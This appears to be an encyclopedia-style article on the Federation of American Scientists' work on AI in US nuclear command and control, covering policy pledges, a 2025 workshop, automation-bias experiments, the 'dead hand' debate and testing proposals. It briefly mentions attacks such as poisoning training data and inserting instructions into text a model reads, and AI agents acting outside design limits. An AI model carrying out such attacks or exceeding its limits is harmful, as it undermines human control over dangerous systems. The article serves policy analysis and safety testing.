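# The Federation of American Scientists on AI in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications

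## FAS, the nuclear command system and US policy before 2025

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on nuclear weapons and other global threats. Since February 2025 it has held two expert meetings and published several papers on artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. NC3 consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of a nuclear attack and carry a leader's orders to the forces. The FAS papers deal mostly with where AI would be safe to use, who should test it, and which steps must stay with a person. FAS has not called for a blanket ban on AI in NC3.

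### The organization, its funders and its papers

Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded FAS in November 1945 as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, and it took its present name in 1946. Its Global Risk Program, which covers nuclear war, pandemics and other events that could cripple or destroy humanity, ran both meetings. Jon Wolfsthal directed the program at the start. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the FAS report on the second meeting, lists Yong-Bee Lim as project leader and Wolfsthal as former director. Matt Korda and Eliana Johns, from another FAS team called the Nuclear Information Project, contributed to that meeting and its report. Their team publishes widely used estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals, based on official documents, freedom-of-information releases and commercial satellite images.

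The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for the meetings. FLI is a nonprofit best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. The Federation of American Scientists' announcement, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), describes an 18-month project that also covered biology, cyber security and military autonomy. FLI's grant record, *Federation of American Scientists (FAS)* (2025), lists the same amount and purpose.

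FLI funded the work and convened the meetings jointly with FAS. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote one of the papers that participants received before the first meeting. FAS states in both reports that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the funder's. Still, FLI has publicly favored slowing AI down, and the first meeting drew heavily on the subject of Aguirre's paper, which is how people behave around machines.

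The documents differ in whose views they present. Each meeting report combines a mostly unattributed summary of what participants said with background papers by individual authors. The first report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), also contains five recommendations that FAS makes in its own name. The 2026 report instead lists policy options, and FAS adds that listing an option does not imply that any participant endorsed it.

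Peter Hays, a former Pentagon space policy adviser, wrote a longer study, *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and takes sole responsibility for its views. The study did not come out of either meeting. FAS also published a memo by one of its fellows, which is likewise best read as one person's proposal. When the FLI project ended in May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) included neither work in its list of the project's reports.

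### From sensor to presidential order

The United States controls more than 3,700 nuclear weapons through NC3, and nobody outside government seems to have an exact count of NC3's parts. FAS's 2025 report gives the number of programs as more than 200 in one place and more than 250 in another. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems. He also distinguishes between two terms that many writers conflate. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the means of exercising it. A launch decision is part of NC2, while the radio link that carries it is part of NC3.

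US doctrine divides the work into five functions, which Shanahan defines roughly as follows:

- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events. Warning of an attack belongs here.
- Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: assessing, reviewing and consulting on whether to use them.
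- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces.
- Force direction: carrying out a decision, whether to launch, to stop, or to destroy or disable weapons.

Hays reproduces the list in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which covers the same work but divides it slightly differently. It makes receiving and executing presidential orders a separate function and combines the management and direction of forces into one.

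*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), gives a deliberately simplified example of a single warning that shows how the functions connect. A satellite or radar detects what looks like a missile launch. Software processes the signal, and an alert goes to command centers under set protocols. Staff there must work out whether the launch is real, where the missile is heading and what it threatens. Decision-support tools, which gather and rank information for the people in charge, combine the sensor data with intelligence reports and live communications into one picture.

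The President then confers with senior military and civilian leaders. The options come from plans that staff wrote long before, though targeting tools may update them as new information arrives. If the President orders a strike, the order has to travel over links that still work under attack, and the crews who receive it have to know that it is authentic. The same links must be able to carry an order to stop. Force management continues throughout, since every step depends on trained crews and working equipment.

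The whole sequence can take minutes in some scenarios, such as Shanahan's example of launch-on-warning, in which a country fires before the incoming missiles land. In others, leaders may have days or weeks. In either case, the President sees evidence that software and staff have already sorted, filtered and summarized, rather than raw radar returns, so an early mistake can look like an established fact. Shanahan worries most about this kind of false confidence, and his concern extends well beyond NC3. An AI tool in an ordinary intelligence system can influence an assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning, without the final decision-makers knowing that AI was involved.

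The boundary is hard to draw because most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces. Saltini and colleagues call this the entanglement problem. An adversary that attacks or jams such a system in a conventional war may appear to be preparing for a nuclear one.

### Always, never and strategic stability

US nuclear weapons must always work when the President properly orders their use, and must never be usable otherwise. People in the field call these requirements "always/never." The technical terms, according to Hays, are positive control for "always" and negative control for "never."

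The two halves can pull against each other. A warning system that reacts to every faint signal will rarely miss an attack but will raise more false alarms, and a system that waits for more proof has the opposite fault. An AI tool that could really tell a missile from a harmless event more accurately would help on both counts, which explains much of the military interest. A tool that is accurate on average but fails in strange ways under unfamiliar conditions would be another matter, since "never" has no allowance for a good average. (The existing safeguards against false alarms come up later, with the proposals for testing.)

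Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. It rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide this because they are hard to find. Shanahan argues that if AI-assisted surveillance could reliably find and follow them, their owner would lose confidence in being able to retaliate, and the pressure to strike early would grow. In 2026, FAS raised the same concern that a country might feel it had to use its weapons or lose them.

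AI could therefore damage stability even if it had no role in launch orders, and the mere belief that a rival had automated its forces might be enough. In its June 2022 AI strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence warned of escalation at machine speed but also saw a chance of better-informed decisions and fewer miscalculations. Shanahan accepts that AI could bring such benefits but expects the risks to outweigh them if it greatly shortens decision time or reduces human involvement. This is a judgment, since Shanahan says no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis.

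### Kinds of AI, and what was already in use

Much of the confusion about AI in NC3 comes from the word "AI." In a background paper for the first FAS meeting, Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson, FAS's associate director for AI and emerging technology policy, first define AI broadly as a computer's ability to do tasks that have traditionally needed human intelligence, then narrow the definition. Rule-based systems follow if/then instructions that people wrote, while machine-learning systems get their behavior from data and so can act in ways their designers did not expect.

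The two authors distinguish predictive from generative AI within machine learning. Predictive AI classifies data, spots anomalies or makes forecasts. It could, for example, find military hardware in satellite images or flag an oddity in early-warning data. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, produces new text, images or audio. It could write a training scenario or, more worryingly, recommend a military action. The authors expect the line between the two to blur as AI agents make predictions and form their own plans.

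The kind of AI matters because different kinds have different faults. Anyone can in principle read a rule-based program line by line, but even experts often cannot explain why a learned system gave a particular answer. Changes to the input too slight for a person to notice can fool a learned system, and an attacker who tampers with its training data can plant errors in advance. It may also do badly when real conditions differ from those in its training data. Generative models can also produce confident falsehoods.

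According to FAS's 2025 report, parts of the nuclear command system already used AI, mainly for early warning and signal processing. According to the meeting summary, the United States uses "classic" (rule-based) AI to combine data from several command centers for tactical warning, and is probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear whether the United States was considering generative AI. Wolfsthal and Stephenson write that the military has used "narrow AI tools for years" for signals intelligence and early warning, both inside and outside NC3.

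Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had concluded that integration of cutting-edge AI was very likely under way. The disagreement is partly about definitions. For example, a rule-based program that merges radar data counts as AI under the broad definition but may not under a narrower one.

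The evidence for the strongest claim is also uneven. Saltini and colleagues point to work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them, but those laboratories research weapons and do not run the command system. The 2025 posture statement of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which directs US nuclear forces and leads the NC3 enterprise, is better evidence because it included a section on NC3 and AI for the first time. The section shows intent but does not establish which tools are in operation, and secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out.

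### The policy baseline

Most later US policy starts from a 2021 recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission urged the government to affirm publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. It conceded that nobody could verify such pledges, but thought them useful because a country that trusts its rivals not to build risky automatic systems has less reason to build one itself.

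In a footnote to the recommendation, the commission supported AI in early warning, launch detection and the combining of sensor data, so it did not mean "human authorization" to exclude machines from the rest of the process. In another footnote, it admitted that some leaders might trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and that a political pledge would probably not change their minds. Some Americans also favor giving machines this role. Wolfsthal and Stephenson cite a 2024 article in which Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for an American "dead hand," an automated system for nuclear response.

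Britain and France made their commitments in 2022. The UK Ministry of Defence promised to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in strategic systems. A month later, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the order itself to the warning and advice behind it. However, the paper does not mention AI or specify which actions are "critical."

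Britain has declined to give details of its "human political control" pledge. In February 2025 Lord Coaker, a defence minister, said that only the Prime Minister can authorize the use of nuclear weapons and that the government does not discuss nuclear command and control in detail (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). A year later another minister, Luke Pollard, repeated the pledge without further explanation (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

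Attempts to spread the joint formula met resistance or indifference. According to Shanahan, the State Department's draft of a 2023 political declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. China made its first joint statement with the United States on the subject on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) has one sentence on it, in which the two leaders affirm the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." China's official summary made the same point, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement a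 first for the two countries.

The American text of this statement covers only "the decision." It does not define human control or provide for any follow-up. Later accounts tend to overstate it. Shanahan, for example, describes it as an agreement that AI must never supplant human judgment in the authorization or execution of a launch. Russia was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had made no comparable statement by the time of the first FAS meeting.

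Congress acted a month after Lima, in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, has the full wording. Its policy sentence matches the one Wolfsthal and Stephenson quote from the House's text. The first of the section's two parts is a "sense of Congress," an opinion without legal force. It supports using AI to protect communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and model how weapons work, and it urges care that AI does not make strategic forces easier to compromise.

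The second part is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards," whether through the functioning of weapons, through the validation of messages from commanders, or by weakening the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, described it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as ensuring that final authorization stays under human control. That reading is generous, because the provision says only what AI "should" not do. It sets no test for a safeguard, does not define a positive human action and does not require any agency to check compliance. It also protects only the human steps that follow the President's decision, and assumes that the President makes that decision.

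The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) finds that governments' efforts still center on keeping a "human in the loop," so that a person must act before a system's output takes effect. The weakness of that approach is clearest when an AI tool reads the warning data, judges an attack to be real and recommends a response, which the President then approves with a few minutes left. This would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement, because a human decided, and probably Section 1638, provided that people also carried out the order. Only the joint paper of 2022 clearly covers the advice as well as the decision, and its three signatories have never agreed in public on how much human involvement in "informing" a president is enough.

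## The February 2025 workshop on human control

On February 27, 2025, FAS and the Future of Life Institute held an all-day, unclassified workshop in Washington on AI in NC3. The 30 participants came from the executive and legislative branches, universities, think tanks, funders and the wider national security community. In four discussions, they covered what AI and NC3 are, where combining them might carry high or unknown risks, how people behave around machines, and China. They had received three papers beforehand: Wolfsthal and Stephenson's on definitions, Aguirre's on how people interact with AI, and Wolfsthal's on where experts might agree. In June 2025, FAS published the papers with a summary of the discussions and five recommendations.

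Participants knew of no US process for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3, and no metrics for comparing AI with other ways to get the same result. Section 1638, then two months old, had set a policy but no test for judging proposals against it. Participants thought there was still time to develop a process and metrics. Much of NC3 runs on equipment too old for modern AI, and its modernization was at an early stage, so planners could still decide where AI belonged before they built the new systems.

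### Which uses worried the participants

Wolfsthal argues that experts who disagree about AI and nuclear weapons in general often agree about particular uses. For example, a skeptic of automation may not object to software that predicts when a component will fail. Wolfsthal therefore advises outsiders to start with the uses that nearly everyone would find unacceptable, rather than trying to rate every part of NC3. The participants sorted the main uses roughly as follows.

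| Use of AI | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Maintenance, logistics and force management | Little risk, and possibly a gain in weapon safety |
| Early warning, where rule-based software merges streams of data | Low stakes |
| Communications, intelligence and surveillance | Useful, but riskier with generative AI |
| Planning, targeting and decision support | Higher risk |

Participants worried more about an AI output when people would have to act on it quickly, when it was based on little real-world data, and when nobody could check it. They therefore ranked predictions of an adversary's behavior among the riskiest forms of decision support. As AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out, there are no training data for fighting nuclear wars. Nobody can check a forecast of how a rival government would react to a limited nuclear strike, whereas a mechanic can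 inspect a part that software has flagged, and maintenance records show how often such predictions come true.

This reasoning applies poorly to early warning, which allows the least time for checking. Elsewhere in the summary, participants express concern about using AI to analyze a situation in real time. The "low stakes" label is defensible for old software whose rules engineers can read, but a switch to machine learning would call for a new rating. Later rankings of these uses conflict.

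### Why a person in the loop may not be in control

Aguirre's paper opens with the false alarm of September 26, 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command center of Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, when the system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that it reported five. Petrov correctly judged that the system had probably malfunctioned, and he did not report an attack to his superiors.

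Aguirre considers Petrov an exception. Most people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence or their own judgment, and a nuclear crisis would make it worse. Missiles arrive within minutes, which leaves little time to verify a warning independently. People rely more on technology under pressure, and they would already distrust the country identified as the attacker. Staff who do not understand an AI system's limits may also misread its output and pass the error up the chain of command. The person at the top would still make the decision, but with little basis for choosing differently. The nuclear security nonprofit NTI (2025) reports a similar concern among its scientific advisers that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient.

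The way software presents a finding can also influence the decision. Wolfsthal compares a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected." Both could be based on the same satellite image. A president who sees only the box is in effect accepting a designer's or model's earlier assessment of urgency. Human briefers also choose their words, but a president can question them, and Congress has confirmed or promoted many of them. Participants wanted more psychological research on how people respond to such framing.

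They also worried about a slower loss of control. Operators who rely on a machine get less practice doing the work themselves and might panic if the machine failed. The formal rules requiring human approval could all stay in place while the people applying them became less able to disagree with the machine. Some participants, however, thought AI might offset human biases by presenting a more balanced analysis. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that people sometimes ignore good advice because it comes from a machine.

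A government's beliefs about a rival's machines could also be dangerous, and secrecy makes mistaken beliefs hard to correct. If it assumes the worst, for example that the rival has wired its warning system directly to its missiles, it might see little point in trying to calm a crisis, since no human would be there to respond. Aguirre adds that it could mistake the rival's AI exercises, tests or routine software updates for preparations to attack.

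Wolfsthal's paper also considers whether powerful AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, might act outside their design limits. Participants suggested keeping agents on physically separate networks so that they could not spread. Wolfsthal called the agents of the time "rudimentary," but that description soon went out of date. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that businesses were rapidly building agents into their systems and that armed forces would very likely adopt them too.

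### Experiments on automation bias

Petrov's case does not show how often people overrule machines, and Aguirre gives no figures. The closest experimental evidence comes from a simple military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person made ten identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds to look each time. In most rounds, the person then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

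People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These figures cover both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance rather than error.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3% for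 cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that undue distrust was much more common than undue trust. The 45% figure is hard to take at face value because it probably includes people who had the right answer from the start and kept it. The number of trials is almost exactly what one would expect if the figure covered every easy round with AI advice.

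The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but its cause is not yet known. Military training may explain it, but fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. AI background did not predict errors once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Cadets responded to how well the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

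Aguirre thinks it unlikely that people would oppose an AI system's report of a launch. In this experiment, most participants kept their answer when the AI was wrong, but they had examined the aircraft and decided before they received its advice. In a nuclear warning, the system usually reports before people have formed a judgment, and a president has no picture to check against a guide, as the participants did. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, such as missing an attack because the system gave no alert. It therefore supports Aguirre's claim that the bias exists, but is much weaker evidence of how large the bias would be in a nuclear crisis.

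Accidents have involved both too much trust in automated systems and too little. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries and a habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the finding. Training operators only to doubt machines would therefore also be dangerous.

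### Whether AI would give leaders more time

Saving time is a large part of the military case for using AI near the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. The President's time to decide runs from the detection of an attack to the last moment when an order could still take effect. If software merges the sensor data and prepares the options faster, the President has more of that time to think. Some FAS workshop participants agreed that this would be a benefit.

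Others feared the opposite, that a quick analysis may encourage a quick decision, and that if the adversary speeds up in response, both sides will have less time. Recent conventional war offers some support for this. Kahn and colleagues write that in the US war against Iran, an AI-supported targeting system called Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped US forces strike thousands of targets in a short period. The commanders used the time they gained for more strikes. A president weighing nuclear retaliation would have far better reasons to pause, but the software would not guarantee that they did.

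FAS replies that the government should first ask whether changes in doctrine or organization, or simpler technology, could provide the same extra time at less risk. It gives no examples, but *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) lists mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, which could add hours. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort" with orders to follow after an attack on the government.

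Changing doctrine may do the most to reduce time pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) links that pressure to the US capability to respond while under attack, before incoming weapons destroy its forces, its command system or even the President. A government that planned to retaliate only after an attack would have less need for a faster warning system. However, it would have to accept terrible losses before acting and rely on forces and communications that could survive the attack.

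### Submarines, mobile missiles and China

AI could undermine that survival without being part of NC3, by finding the submarines and mobile launchers on which retaliation depends. In Wolfsthal's example, China might deploy large numbers of underwater drones and use AI to model ocean currents, temperatures and sound, which would help it pick out American submarines from the background. On land, AI could search satellite images and other sensor data for mobile launchers and keep track of them between sightings. The attacker would also have to strike before the targets moved, and faster planning with AI would help.

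Wolfsthal connects this with Russian and Chinese fears of a "splendid strike," in which the United States would destroy much of a rival's nuclear force, mostly with conventional weapons, and use missile defenses against whatever the rival fired back. The United States would still have far more nuclear weapons than its opponent. Even if such an attack were not feasible, a government that thought it possible might build more weapons or plan to fire early. Yet Wolfsthal finds it hard to imagine a president telling the Navy to stop improving its search for enemy submarines.

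Two academic experts on China spoke to the participants. Some experts at the workshop suspected that China was enlarging its arsenal partly because it doubted that its weapons would survive, and American use of AI to analyze images could add to that doubt. AI could also help China predict the movements of American search systems and hide from them. China relies more on its mobile land missiles because its missile submarines are relatively noisy and have been a low priority.

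China's intentions for its own command system remained unclear. The experts described a Chinese military moving toward "intelligent warfare" under increasingly centralized command, and a debate with views ranging from concern to optimism. Xi has concentrated power and would have to be willing to trust an AI system's judgment. These were informed guesses, because little public information is available. Participants also discussed, but did not settle, whether anything China did should change the American assessment of AI's risks. They suggested unofficial talks between experts from the two countries.

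The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) treats the structure of the nuclear balance as a separate risk from AI in NC3. FAS's recommendations cover only NC3, so they would do little about AI used to find submarines and missiles.

### The five recommendations

The recommendations of the Federation of American Scientists differ a good deal in how much they would actually require.

1. Establish clear governance. NC3 bodies and other agencies should write guidelines and metrics for judging proposed uses of AI, with a human in the loop. This asks for a definite product, but FAS does not name a responsible office, set a deadline or propose any metrics.
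2. Prioritize human control. The government should turn "meaningful human control" into technical requirements, training and doctrine, and keep AI out of the most sensitive components, such as launch authority. The bar on launch authority is the most concrete item in the whole list. FAS does not define meaningful control, and the workshop summary leaves that task to the expert community.
3. Compare alternatives before adopting AI. An agency could start doing this at once by refusing to approve any proposal that lacked such a comparison. It would still need a way to measure the risks on each side.
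4. Create channels for talks with other nuclear powers, beginning with shared terms and confidence-building measures. FAS gives a sensible order of work, without naming a forum or a first meeting.
5. Invest in human expertise, with training in critical thinking about AI under high stress. FAS sets no standard for success, though exercises could measure how often trainees accept planted errors and reject sound advice.

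The first recommendation centers on keeping a human in the loop, although Aguirre argues that such a person may have little real control. The second and fifth recommendations partly address this objection, but only if the requirements give people enough time and independent information to disagree. Training operators would also not help an unprepared president.

### The case for an American "dead hand"

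Lowther and McGiffin, the deterrence specialists whom Wolfsthal and Stephenson cite, would cross the line that FAS draws at launch authority. Their *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) proposed that the United States consider an automated system for nuclear retaliation. They returned to the idea in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Both articles appeared in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine.

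The 2019 article starts from "attack-time compression", the shrinking time available to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, while land-based missiles need about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes, and a stealthy cruise missile might escape detection. An enemy that expected to disable NC3 before the President could respond might be tempted to strike.

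Lowther and McGiffin offer four options: build forces that can survive a first strike, strike first when intelligence indicates a coming attack, put rivals under the same time pressure in the hope of a treaty, or automate. Under the last option, the President would approve responses in advance, and the AI system would detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces. They concede that AI has failed many times and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way a computer learned the board game Go.

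Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed this up as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. Lowther wrote that AI was only one of four options, and that humans make mistakes too, so safety has always depended on layers of protection rather than perfect individuals. That is a fair point about the article as a whole, but Field's summary still fits the automated option, in which no person would act between the detection of an attack and the order to respond.

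O'Brien disputes the threat itself, arguing that Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long route, which gives leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington have been a danger for decades. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, so retaliation does not depend on a decision within six minutes.

O'Brien also doubts the data that an AI would receive. Both players of Go can see the whole board, whereas a nuclear adversary would feed false information to American sensors before a war and attack them once the war began. Lowther's prediction of rapid progress in AI has held up well since 2019, but even a much better model would depend on sensors that an enemy can deceive or destroy. O'Brien would instead use AI to help analysts, and gives the example of the Aleksandrovsk, a Soviet cargo ship photographed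 loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba in 1962. The CIA did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended.

Automation may still make nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. All respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. In the version shown to some of them, chosen at random, an automated system would carry out the threat. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. It made the politicians nine points more willing to back down, though on average they did not find the threat more credible.

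This is some evidence that an automated response can influence an opponent, but the scenario tested a Russian threat made for conquest, not an American system for deterring attack. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automated launch for NATO countries because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation. They recommend stronger second-strike forces, which would give a country less reason to automate out of fear, and a treaty against automated launch, even though compliance might be impossible to verify.

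## Proposals for testing and certifying AI, 2025 to January 2026

Participants at the February 2025 workshop knew of no US process for judging whether an AI system belonged in NC3. Two later FAS publications propose parts of such a process. A June 2025 policy memo describes three tests for AI systems, and Hays's *On the Precipice* (January 2026) proposes a new authority with the legal power to certify them.

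### The memo's three tests

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* identifies its author only as "an AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellow." Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt (2025), in *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future*, date the memo June 11, 2025, and list the six fellows who worked part-time with FAS in the first half of that year. Maria Dooling probably wrote the memo, since she is the only one of the six whose listed fields include nuclear security. Her short FAS biography, *Maria Dooling*, lists AI, nuclear nonproliferation and arms control among her research subjects.

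The fellow argues that keeping a human in the loop leaves other problems unsolved. Three of these come from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and each has its own test.

The first test is for confabulation, in which a generative model confidently presents something false. Public measures of this show little about how a model would handle military data, so the fellow wants trials on data like that used in the real system, some of it highly secret. Such trials can rule out frequent errors much more easily than rare ones. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a system that makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials could still have an error rate of about one in 1,000. Trials involving a nuclear attack would also have to rely on simulations. A predictive tool that reads radar data would need a different test, for false alarms and missed missiles,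 because confabulation is a fault of generative AI.

In the second test, operators use the system under realistic conditions, such as fatigue, distraction or pressure. The aim is to measure automation bias and how much oversight people actually exercise. A good version would include some deliberately wrong outputs and a comparison group working without the system. The fellow mentions only operators, though the President and senior advisers would also have to judge the system's outputs.

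The third test is a simulated attack on the system and its operators together. An attacker might poison the training data or insert instructions into text that the model reads. The fellow would use "a range of known attacks," which is a reasonable minimum, but a capable enemy would presumably keep a new attack in reserve for a war.

Five bodies would write the framework: STRATCOM, the Pentagon's policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has experience in attacking AI systems to find their flaws. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which already handles AI testing for the department, would then apply the framework with STRATCOM, which knows how its forces would use the tools. But STRATCOM would then be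 helping to write the rules and judge the results while also being the main customer for the tools.

The fellow also wants DARPA and the CDAO to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defense and energy officials endorse military requirements and approve trade-offs in the nuclear modernization program, which will cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years. The council's members know nuclear policy, operations and weapons production, but none of them represents an office that specializes in AI. DARPA could contribute findings from early research, and the CDAO could contribute test results from systems already in use. They could attend a subcommittee without a change in the law, because the statute lets the council organize its own subcommittees. However, the duties the fellow describes mostly concern weapons and delivery systems, so it is unclear how much say a seat would give either office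 over warning software.

None of the three tests has a pass mark. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, suggests setting one for the whole nuclear command system, as a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch. Engineers would still have to work out how much of that risk a single program could contribute. Nuclear safety has long used numerical limits like this, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes the use of a supposed AI race with China to justify dropping them.

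*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, another Federation of American Scientists memo from the same group of fellows, found that the Pentagon had no standardized, comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI. Three months later, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quoted Wolfsthal as saying that the Pentagon had no standing guidance on AI in NC3, "as far as we can tell."

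### The safeguards already in place

Hays begins with the existing protections against error, some of which grew out of two false alarms at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. A training tape caused the first, in 1979, and a failed computer chip caused the second, in 1980. Each time, the warning system showed a Soviet attack and US nuclear forces went on heightened alert. In 1979 officials held a threat assessment conference but did not move on to the missile attack conference that would have followed if they had believed the warning.

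The main technical safeguard, called dual phenomenology, is to confirm any warning with two kinds of sensor. Hays quotes Pentagon guidance calling for "two independent information sources using different physical principles," such as infrared satellites and radar. The satellites detect the heat of a launch, and the radar detects the missile itself. Reflected sunlight can resemble a launch in infrared data, but it produces no radar echo. Hays presents the guidance as a response to the two false alarms, although the quoted wording comes from a handbook revised in 2020.

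In both incidents the sensors were working, but the computers that handled the warnings were faulty. A second sensor therefore helps only if its data reach people by a route that avoids the faulty machine. This matters for AI because one of its most popular uses is merging data from many sensors. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a NORAD system called Pathfinder that combines more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Operators can assess threats faster than they could when the data sat in separate systems. But if they saw only the merged picture, one software fault could make two independent sensors appear to agree.

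Other safeguards apply after the President has made a decision. Under the two-person rule, two authorized operators must each confirm an order and act on it. Split-knowledge arrangements ensure that no one person has enough information to complete a critical step. Most US weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with the right code. These measures work very well against a rogue officer or a forged order, but they offer little protection against a real order based on a false warning, since both operators would correctly find it authentic.

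### Where AI would enter a first-strike crisis

Hays uses an imagined Russian first strike to show where AI might help or do harm. In the scenario, diplomacy between Russia and NATO has collapsed after months of cyberattacks, including attempts to poison the data used to train American AI systems. Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles. US infrared satellites pick up heat that could mean launch preparations, and radars, including one in Alaska, record unusually strong reflections over the Arctic, but neither the satellites nor the radars have detected a missile.

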